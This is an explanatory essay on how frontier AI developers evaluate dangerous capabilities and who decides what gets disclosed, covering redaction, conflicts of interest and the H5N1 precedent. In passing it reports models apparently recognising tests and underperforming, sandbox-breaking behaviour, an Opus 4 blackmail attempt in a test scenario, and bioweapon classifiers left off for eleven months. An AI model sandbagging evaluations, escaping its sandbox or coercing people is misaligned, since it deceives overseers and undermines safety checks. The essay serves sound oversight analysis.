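# Third-party review of dangerous-capability findings at frontier AI developers

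## What a dangerous-capability finding is and who decides whether it is published

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable AI models, or models close to them. They test these models for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. A capability finding is the result of such a test together with the judgement drawn from it. In most cases the developer also makes the disclosure decision, which is the choice of what part of the finding to release, to whom and when. Because the company can gain or lose from what the public reads, researchers and, more recently, some developers have proposed that independent evaluators or government bodies make that decision, or at least check it.

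### From a threat to a judgement

An evaluation starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI system could plausibly bring about a catastrophe. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compares the safety policies of twelve developers. The three threats that recur most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Nine of the twelve policies also set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger protections. In the version of OpenAI's policy that METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and "Critical" if, among other things, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic draws a similar line between CB-1, which concerns known chemical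 and biological weapons, and CB-2, which concerns novel ones.

Testers cannot check such a threat directly by having someone build the weapon, so they use substitute tasks. Some are written questions, such as the tests on laboratory protocols and on troubleshooting in virology listed in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). Others simulate the work. The outside evaluator Sequitur Research had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation, according to passages reproduced in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A substitute task can measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of a test on pathogens that may measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon.

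The tester then has to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal hides what the model can do, as does a poor prompt or a missing software tool. One remedy for refusals is to test a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training, as Anthropic did when it measured how well Claude Opus 5.5 could run a simulated covert influence campaign. Elicitation has become harder because recent models often seem to notice the test. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one Anthropic model with stricter and looser safeguards, voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If a model performs below its ability when it detects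 a test, a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability.

A biology exercise that Anthropic ran with Mythos 5.2 illustrates scoring and the comparison with a threshold. Anthropic described the exercise in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports test results when it releases a model, and the blogger thezvi quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants had 16 hours to work with the model on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders then marked their reports. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Yet the graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they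 could not have finished in time without the model.

These numbers support different conclusions. Anthropic also noted that Mythos 5.2 relied on superficially relevant literature and overrated the novelty of small variations, and it decided that the model had not reached CB-2. It had reasoned similarly about Opus 5.5 in September, when it wrote in that model's *System Card* (2026) that failure modes limited the model's ability to replace scarce human expertise. thezvi agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but objects that Anthropic has not explained what higher score would have changed it. The objection is sound, because the threshold is defined in words and the developer has to judge which scores meet it.

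The developer also writes the definition of a dangerous capability. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in August 2026. A Russian-language news report, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), describes the change as a loosening, because the threshold used to cover models that significantly help attackers and now covers only those that functionally replace scarce human expertise.

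Different testers can reach different results on the same model. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in biology, and its own tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found some gains and some losses. thezvi guesses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model recognised the tests and underperformed, and OpenAI did report more signs of evaluation awareness than in the earlier model.

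When a model crosses a threshold, the developer applies safeguards, tests them, and makes a second assessment of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The safeguards in Fable 5.2 include classifiers, which are programs that screen requests. They block most biology research tasks, and an older model, Opus 5, answers instead. Organisations that want the less restricted Mythos version can apply through a verification programme. A finding therefore covers the state of these safeguards as much as the model's scores.

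### What a developer can publish or withhold

A developer can release some parts of a finding and keep others back. Publication helps and harms different people in each case.

| Part of the finding | Whom publication helps | Whom it could harm |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Governments and researchers who track how fast an ability grows; customers who compare models | The developer, if the number alarms regulators or investors; the public, if it points attackers to the most useful model |
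| Method (tasks, grading rules, elicitation) | Other testers who want to repeat or criticise the work | The public, if the tasks spell out the hard steps of making a weapon; later testers, if the answers enter training data |
| Transcripts of the model's work | Reviewers who want to see why the model failed or succeeded | The public, if a transcript contains working instructions; people whose private words appear in it |
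| Threshold judgement | Anyone who relies on the developer's safety policy | Chiefly the developer |
| State of the safeguards | Customers, regulators and security researchers | The public, if the description shows a way around them |

OpenAI's Bio-Probe test shows why a developer might publish a score but keep the tasks private. The model must predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, and OpenAI built the test from 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public, as Turner reports. Publishing the tasks would make the test useless and reveal the academics' unpublished work. An outside reviewer could still read them in confidence.

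The case for secrecy is weakest for the threshold judgement. An attacker learns almost nothing from the sentence "this model has not reached CB-2". But its exact wording matters because the consequences for the developer can be large. Crossing a threshold may lead to costly safeguards or a delayed release. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the commentator Brinsa (2026), quotes the private version of the same document, where the company added that it "seems plausible" that the overall speed-up did exceed two.

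Whether it is safe to publish a gap in a safeguard depends on whether the gap is still open. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for eleven months, until April 2026, on the platforms where contractors converse with its models to provide feedback. An internal software flag had disabled both the blocking and the logging, and the gap covered 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the conversations with another model, which picked out 1,197 suspicious transcripts, and the company found no clearly malicious use. Publishing the gap while it was open would have told 50,000 contractors how to get past the filters. By August the gap was mainly an embarrassment, and Anthropic disclosed it, which shows that developers do sometimes publish bad news about themselves.

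### System cards and risk reports

That disclosure came in a risk report, a document in which a developer argues how much risk its models pose and gives its evidence. A system card, by contrast, covers one release. OpenAI's addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6, for instance, describes the training data, tests of useful abilities, dangerous-capability evaluations and safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is broader and includes unreleased models. Its case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is a chain of eight claims, one of which is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report also has a section on the scope of its redactions.

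The choice of document affects what the public can learn. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company which reports only at release may never mention models it uses in-house for research. The paper favours a separate report at least every 90 days, and sooner after any significant change. It also proposes publishing a high-level summary and giving regulators and trusted evaluators a fuller private report. Anthropic's risk reports already come in two versions. For a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) gave the complete text to an internal stress-testing team, its wider technical staff and METR, and published a redacted version.

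### Good and bad reasons for withholding

Anthropic said those passages were removed because some would have directly increased the risk of misuse and others would have revealed commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit".

The misuse ground is based on the idea of an information hazard, a true statement whose publication could help someone do harm. The plainest example is a transcript with correct instructions for a dangerous step. A note on which request got past a classifier is also a hazard, even without such instructions, because it saves an attacker weeks of trial and error.

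Trade secrets include a model's architecture, its training methods and the computing power behind it. Charnock and colleagues note that figures on computing power could reveal a new training run well before release and push rivals to speed up their own work. Privacy protects customers whose conversations appear in the evidence. Legal privilege, the rule that keeps a client's exchanges with its lawyers confidential, may cover parts of an incident investigation. These are all legitimate reasons, and a careful outside reviewer would accept many redactions based on them.

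A company may also withhold a finding because it is unwelcome. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to be reluctant to disclose stress tests that reveal weak safeguards, or internal uses with little human oversight. They also point out that a company required to publish whatever it finds may stop looking closely. They propose letting outside reviewers keep some results confidential, which would encourage companies to be candid with reviewers but leave the public uninformed about those results.

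One way to tell the motives apart is to ask whether the company would have cut the same kind of passage from a flattering result. Nobody can answer that from the public text alone, and the motives often overlap. In November 2026 METR published a heavily redacted analysis of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could also give others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. Both of his reasons may be true, but readers can't weigh them without seeing the passages.

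### Who holds which power

Arrangements for outside review differ mainly in how they divide a handful of powers.

The most basic requirement for outside review is access to the full text, because without it a reviewer can criticise only what the developer chose to publish. In its review of a report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) worked from the unredacted original and judged Anthropic's redactions on four criteria, including their scope.

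A redaction right is the power to remove specified kinds of information before publication. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). A right that broad can remove nearly all the support for a review's conclusions when the review relies mostly on non-public evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic accepted narrower terms for an embedded assessment, in which METR staff get employee-like access to Anthropic's systems, staff and documents. For that assessment, Anthropic may redact only information such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

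A publication veto is the power to stop a report from being published at all. Anthropic held one over an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but did not use it. If it had, the public might never have learned that the review existed.

Editorial control is the power to decide what a report says and concludes. The testing company Gray Swan (2026) claims full editorial control over its public evaluations, which it pays for itself, and contrasts them with the private evaluations it conducts for AI developers. A reviewer can keep editorial control even when the developer has the right to redact the report. For example, METR's conclusions remain its own even where Anthropic has removed the evidence for them.

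METR has negotiated a partial remedy for redactions, the materiality statement, in which a reviewer tells the public whether the redacted passages matter to the conclusions. In the review of automated research, METR was free to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers still have to trust the reviewer, but the reviewer has read the missing text and did not write the original.

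Reviewers with the same access can have very different powers. A reviewer who advises gives an opinion that the developer may ignore, as when Anthropic asked METR in 2025 to comment on its proposed redactions. A reviewer who attests states an opinion publicly. Under the embedded arrangement, METR may describe the nature of a cut and say whether it thinks the cut is justified, without revealing the content, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. A reviewer who decides can release a passage over the developer's objection. METR has the final say on whether its embedded assessments are published, but Anthropic can still make cuts within the agreed categories.

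### The default in late 2026

For most findings, the developer runs the tests, writes the system card and publishes it. Outside bodies often take part, usually at the company's invitation. Help Net Security names the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR as testers of Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers engage outside assessors at the times and depths they expect to be most informative, and give them only the minimum information necessary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a more ambitious goal of closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

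A few laws and contracts like Anthropic's with METR limit the developer's discretion. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, but it does not require third-party evaluation. Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies themselves will decide what to tell the public and share privately about models in internal use until the risks of disclosure are clearer.

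## The argument from conflict of interest

The case for outside review usually begins with the developer's stake in what the public reads. This stake creates a conflict of interest, which is a feature of the developer's situation and not proof of bad faith. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which deals with medicine, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about a primary one. A doctor's primary interest is the patient's welfare, and the secondary interest is often money. For a developer writing a system card, the primary interest is an accurate account of the danger, and the secondary interests include sales, the release date and the company's valuation.

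On this definition, the conflict exists whether or not anyone gives in to it. The committee explains that policies look at circumstances instead of motives because outsiders can rarely establish why a person made a decision, and the motives of institutions are usually even more opaque. Judging the decision itself is no easier, because most of the people it affects lack the knowledge to do so, and experts may reach a verdict only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls with plausible reasons on each side, as redactions often are.

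The analogy with medicine is imperfect because doctors accept as part of their role that patients come first, whereas no comparable professional code binds an AI company. The argument therefore has to rest on what developers claim to be doing when they publish safety policies and test results.

### The premises

The argument has five premises:

1. The developer holds the evidence and decides what to release.
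2. The developer gains or loses by what the public reads.
3. Outsiders cannot tell a redaction made for security from one made for convenience.
4. A stake in the outcome biases judgement, even when the person judging is sincere.
5. A reviewer without that stake would decide better.

If they all hold, someone other than the developer should make the disclosure decision or at least check it.

The developer does not fully control the evidence, because anyone can test a model once it is on sale. But outsiders usually get only the version with safeguards. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure the dangerous chemistry knowledge of four commercial models. They had no access to the versions without safeguards, so they had to use questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. Outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only in-house.

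### Reasons to understate a danger

A developer can face new regulation, costs and delays if its model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold, so it has reason to prefer a low evaluation result or a lenient reading of a high one.

Stein-Perlman's (2025) main complaint in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* is that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test scores without explaining why those scores meant safety. OpenAI reported four biology tests for its model o3. The model did well on the first and matched or beat human experts on the other three, yet OpenAI concluded that o3 had not reached its High threshold and did not say what result would have led to a different conclusion. DeepMind supported a similar conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro with six multiple-choice tests and no comparison with human performance. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7,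 it said that one biology test was too easy to rule out danger. For Claude 4, it reported that the models were below the threshold on the same test but left out that caveat.

Stein-Perlman also argues that weak elicitation made models look less capable than they were:

- Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of a test of AI research skills, on which METR had measured 0.51 for the same model.
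- DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of this kind, then about 0.72 after it allowed the model several attempts.
- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%.

These examples all point towards understatement, but Stein-Perlman says that he cherry-picked them because the public information does not permit a systematic analysis. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman also accepts that Meta's model was not dangerous, although Meta's tests could not have shown that. One commenter on the post defended high thresholds, arguing that tests leave out much of what makes real work hard, such as long-term memory. The critique shows that readers could not check the companies' conclusions, but it does not show whether the cause was self-interest, haste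 or an immature science.

Developers also differed in which test results they reported. Bowen and colleagues distinguish tests of a model's raw ability from tests of the model with its safeguards on. They found that OpenAI reported both for o1, Anthropic reported only the first kind for Claude 3.5, and Google reported only the second for Gemini 1.5. Meta wrote one sentence about Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1. These omissions matter because neither kind of result means much without the other. In Bowen and colleagues' own trial, GPT-4o scored between 70% and 75% on the chemistry questions and complied with half of the dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 had similar knowledge but complied with fewer than 15%.

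Late and missing reports caused open disputes in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but published its model card, a shorter document similar to a system card, weeks later. Google had promised the Biden White House that it would publish reports for all significant new public models. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports the defence that this promise did not specifically require publishing the report alongside the model. Even if that reading is right, nobody outside Google could tell for weeks whether it had tested the model for dangerous abilities. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the company said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need one. That reply is reasonable if the classification is sound, but OpenAI classified the model itself.

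Developers have reported more fully since then. OpenAI opened a public Safety Evaluations Hub in May 2025, and by 2026 system cards routinely included results from outside testers. But the problem of interpretation remains. More than a year after Stein-Perlman's complaint, thezvi repeated it, objecting that Anthropic never said which score would have changed the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.2.

### Reasons to overstate a danger

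A frightening result can also advertise a product. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited concerns about malicious use and called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure. Some critics suggested that OpenAI had exaggerated the model's power in order to create hype, according to IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language*. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton called the technology unremarkable. The digital-rights group EFF took no side on the decision but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* pointed out that other researchers could not fully verify the results because OpenAI had withheld the model.

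OpenAI later released the model in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, it released a version at 8% of full size, then one at about a quarter, and partnered with research institutions that studied the complete model. When OpenAI published the full version in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", according to The Verge (2019). This does not settle the dispute, because the danger may have been small from the start or the delay may have helped. Other groups had built similar models by then, so the effect of OpenAI's decision is hard to isolate.

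Omissions can make a finding more alarming as well as more reassuring. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) discusses a story about GPT-4's behaviour that OpenAI published in the model's system card without mentioning the prompts and interventions of the humans involved. Public speakers have repeated the story with the same omission.

The charge that such warnings are publicity returned on a larger scale in April 2026. Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, and offered it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this fear-based marketing. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* relays an interview in which he compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then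 sells shelters for $100 million. He conceded that some safety concerns were legitimate. As the head of a rival company, he also had a stake of his own. Yann LeCun, who also runs an AI company, attributed the "Mythos drama" to self-delusion in a post that NewsX's *'Mythos Drama'* reproduces.

More specific criticisms came from people who looked at the results. Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, objected that Anthropic had tested the model with a standard protection switched off, which made the task easier than a real attack. Ta Nea's *Anthropic* (2026), an article in a Greek daily, collects further doubts:

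- Anthropic reported "thousands" of previously unknown flaws, but humans had reviewed only about 198.
- The model's 72.4% success rate against flaws in part of the Firefox browser fell to about 4% without two unusual flaws. Anthropic acknowledged this on page 52 of the system card.
- The security company AISLE reproduced one of the showcased discoveries with eight openly available models, one of them very small.
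- The announcement coincided with Anthropic's preparations for a possible stock-market flotation at about $380 billion.

Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared the claims with the public evidence. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, which mostly measure the ability to exploit a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the scepticism arose because evaluators had tested an earlier, weaker version of Mythos.

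The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, but Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in free use of the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both skills, but Epoch's evidence clearly supports the claim for only one. Even this outside check relied partly on figures from Anthropic and its partners.

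Two commentators have since argued about what motivates such warnings. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that even a sincere warning can work as advertising, intentionally or not, because investors expect the most valuable companies to sell the most powerful technology. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that researchers without ties to the companies are just as worried. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. He also shows that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the danger in 2013, years before he had a company to promote.

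Alexander's evidence is a good answer to the charge of insincerity, but the argument from conflict of interest does not depend on that charge. A developer can sincerely fear AI in general and still make an inaccurate claim about a particular model. The two-way incentive also makes bias in developers' reports harder to correct for. Readers could adjust for it if they knew that a company always played down danger, but the same company may want customers to think a model is powerful and regulators to think it is well under control.

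### Whether silence gives a company away

A result from economics challenges the claim that outsiders cannot tell a necessary redaction from a convenient one. Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that under certain conditions hiding bad news does not work. If every company with a below-average result keeps quiet, readers assume that a silent company has a poor result, so the best of the silent companies gains by publishing. Once it does, the average among the rest falls, and the next best has reason to publish too. This continues until only the company with the worst result has nothing to gain by publishing, so readers can treat silence as the worst possible news.

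The reasoning fails when a company may have an innocent reason for silence. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) considers managers who may or may not have information to disclose. Investors cannot tell which managers are hiding something, so those with bad news can pass for managers with no news. Outsiders were in the same position with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because they did not know whether test results existed. A genuine information hazard also gives a company an innocent reason for silence, which can hide bad news.

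A small example shows how much cover. Let x measure how favourable a finding is to the company, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each finding is safe to publish with probability p, whatever its x. The company publishes a safe finding if x is at least some cutoff t, and otherwise stays silent. Readers see only the silence, which has two sources:

- With probability 1 − p the finding is unsafe to publish. These findings average 1/2.
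- With probability p·t the finding is safe to publish but falls below the cutoff. These findings average t/2.

The average finding behind a silence is therefore [(1 − p)/2 + p·t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p·t]. At the cutoff the company does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this average must equal t. Rearranging gives

p·t²/2 + (1 − p)·t − (1 − p)/2 = 0.

| Chance that a finding is safe to publish (p) | Cutoff below which the company hides it (t) | Findings that stay unpublished | Share of those hidden for convenience |
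|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As real hazards become rarer, the company withholds a narrower range of findings. But it withholds a larger share of them because that suits the company, not because they are hazardous, and readers still cannot tell which ones these are.

Suppose that a reviewer reads every withheld finding and publicly certifies the ones that are unsafe to publish. Safety then can't explain a developer's silence unless there is a certificate, so Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning applies again and t falls to 0. The reviewer needs full access and the freedom to speak, but not the power to publish the finding. However, coverage must be almost complete. With p at 0.5, certifying nine in ten of the unsafe findings lowers t only to 0.23, and certifying 99 in 100 lowers it to 0.09.

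Certification achieves less if the worst findings are also the most hazardous to publish, which may well be true of biological weapons. Suppose that the chance that a finding is safe to publish equals x. Half of all findings are still publishable, but t falls from 0.41 to 0.32 because readers take even an innocent silence as a bad sign. A reviewer's certificates would again expose the convenient omissions. But the average certified finding falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and most of the very worst results remain unpublished with the reviewer's approval. To inform the public, the reviewer would also have to disclose something about the content, such as whether the model has crossed a threshold. A company with a terrible but publishable result would also gain much from a certificate, so it would press the reviewer to define hazards broadly.

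This model is only an illustration when applied to AI findings, because nobody has measured p and a real finding does not reduce to one number. The model also assumes that readers know which results the company would like to hide, but the two-way incentive makes that doubtful. Finally, it assumes that what the company publishes is accurate. A developer can truthfully publish a low score from a poorly elicited test, and certifying the redactions would not reveal that problem.

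### How interest affects sincere judgement

The National Academies committee cites social science research suggesting that even small gifts can influence people's decisions, and that people may not notice it. Drug trials offer evidence from a setting closer to AI testing, since in both a company pays for tests of its own product.

The psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues, in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), compared 74 trials in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the versions published in medical journals. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that suggested success, and only three were published in a form that agreed with the FDA's assessment. A doctor who read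 the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA considered 51% positive. The researchers could not tell how often sponsors had withheld papers and how often journals had rejected them.

Evidence of selective publication may not show that a stake in the result affects judgement, because the selection could be deliberate. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) addresses judgement more directly. In this review, industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices reached favourable conclusions about 1.3 times as often as other studies, although they were no worse on most standard measures of quality. Their conclusions also agreed less often with their own results. This suggests that a stake affects how people interpret data, but the review cannot distinguish unintended bias from deliberate misrepresentation. AI developers also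 have to interpret data when they decide whether a set of scores meets a threshold defined in words.

Turner and his co-authors could measure the gap only because the FDA held the full results. No agency holds every frontier developer's complete test results, so nobody knows how large the equivalent gap is in AI. In a 2022 update on newer antidepressants, Turner's group found that seven of 15 negative trials had been published as negative. The improvement followed a 2007 US law that required companies to register trials and report results, though the comparison cannot prove that the law caused it.

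### Whether a reviewer would decide better

Developers already have reasons to report honestly, because a company that conceals a danger risks lawsuits, the loss of its customers' trust and exposure by rivals. Critics noticed the missing cards in 2025, and outside researchers caught Meta's weak elicitation. But these pressures work only where someone can detect the problem, so they do little for unreleased models or redacted passages. They can also hurt developers that report candidly. When Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in a fictional test scenario, some users said the results made them distrust the company. Goldman feared that the backlash would lead other developers to disclose less.

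Another objection is that developers understand the hazards best. The private sector does hold much of the expertise and data needed for evaluations, as Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues acknowledge in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*. They add that some tests of weapons-related risks require classified information, which government bodies can obtain more easily. Knowing a model is also different from knowing how people might misuse it. During the GPT-2 dispute, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) argued that analysing misuse requires several kinds of specialist and a deep understanding of the history of related fields. A reviewer can ask the developer for its reasons and still reach a separate judgement.

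The premise about reviewers is the most vulnerable of the five because it assumes that disinterested reviewers exist. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that outside evaluators who depend on AI companies for work may favour them to keep the relationship. There is evidence of the same problem in financial auditing. Besides money, the National Academies committee lists professional advancement and recognition as secondary interests, and an evaluator may gain both from an alarming discovery. A government may want its own country's companies to succeed, or prefer to keep a capability secret for its own use.

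To act as a check, a reviewer needs only to have different interests from the developer, so that the two are unlikely to make the same convenient mistake. Giving the reviewer the final decision requires more confidence in the reviewer's judgement, because a reviewer who wrongly releases instructions for a weapon cannot take them back. The reviewer can later reverse a wrongly approved redaction, although the public may have relied on an incomplete report in the meantime.

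## Two government precedents: the H5N1 papers and software vulnerabilities

The US government has faced similar disclosure decisions in virology and computer security. In 2011 and 2012, an advisory board reviewed two unpublished papers on bird flu. A group of agencies decides which software flaws to report to the manufacturer and which to keep for spying and hacking.

### The board's two recommendations

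H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but by early 2012 it had killed 59% of those known to have caught it. Until 2011 nobody knew whether it could adapt to spread through the air between mammals. Two groups then made versions that spread this way between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted his group's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*.

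The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, whether and how the journals should publish the work. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that they publish the main result without the details that would let others repeat it. Members called this recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. They wanted health officials to know that the virus could become a pandemic threat, although publishing the result would also show anyone who wanted to make such a virus that it could be done.

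The authors then revised their papers. They clarified their claims at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, where participants discussed further unpublished data. The board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March, questioned the authors and heard a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific revision.

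The board favoured unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant near-term risk, or the risk was too great for any benefit to justify. The majority gave three main reasons for its new position:

- The revised papers did not appear to describe a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so they would not immediately help an attacker.
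- New evidence about how the virus was evolving in the wild suggested that knowledge of specific mutations could improve surveillance and preparations for a pandemic.
- Other countries might think that the United States was withholding useful health information, which could damage cooperation against pandemic flu.

The minority thought that Fouchier's paper did describe such a virus and would enable misuse in the near term. It also doubted the benefits, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread.

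The two sides therefore disagreed about what the paper showed, as well as about how to weigh risks and benefits. All 18 voting members could read the full manuscript and question its author, so full access does not guarantee that competent reviewers will agree. NSABB published the vote and the minority's reasons, which let readers see how contested the decision was. If an AI evaluator issues only a single verdict on a redaction, readers can't tell whether its reviewers disagreed.

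### Why the redaction plan failed

The December plan depended on giving the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them, such as health officials in affected countries, but no workable channel for doing so existed. In March both the majority and the minority called for one, and the board noted that many of the difficulties were legal. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), discussions within the government had by then led to the conclusion that nobody could build such a channel quickly, if at all.

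Export-control law was one of the obstacles. US rules largely exempt research that scientists publish openly, but a methods section withheld for security reasons could lose that exemption. Many of the people who needed the section worked abroad, and a scientist might have needed a licence to send it to them. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*, and granted one in April 2012.

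These problems may have affected the vote. In its 2012 findings, NSABB justified publication mainly by the content of the papers and the benefits of sharing them. NSABB (2016) later wrote that it had "found legal and logistical barriers to redaction" and ultimately recommended publication in full. If members voted for publication partly because they could not release the details selectively, their decision is weaker evidence that the papers were safe.

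The review also came late. Fouchier had already presented his results at a scientific conference. *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* had reported on them in September 2011, before the National Institutes of Health (NIH) requested a review, according to Tiki-Toki's online timeline *H5N1*. The board concluded that institutions should identify such problems early in a project, not when a manuscript is ready. The day before the board announced its new position, the government issued a policy requiring federal agencies to review the risks of research on 15 pathogens and toxins, as CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported.

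Finally, the board could only advise. Its recommendations went to the NIH director and the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department would make the decision (NSABB, 2012). The secretary agreed with the board on 20 April, according to NIH's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. The journals then had to decide whether to follow the government's advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

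### The dispute over the second meeting

Michael Osterholm, a board member who directs an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. In a letter that leaked in April 2012, he wrote that NIH officials had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) gives the fullest account of his complaint, but Osterholm's centre publishes that news service. Maher reported the same charge for *Nature* in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*.

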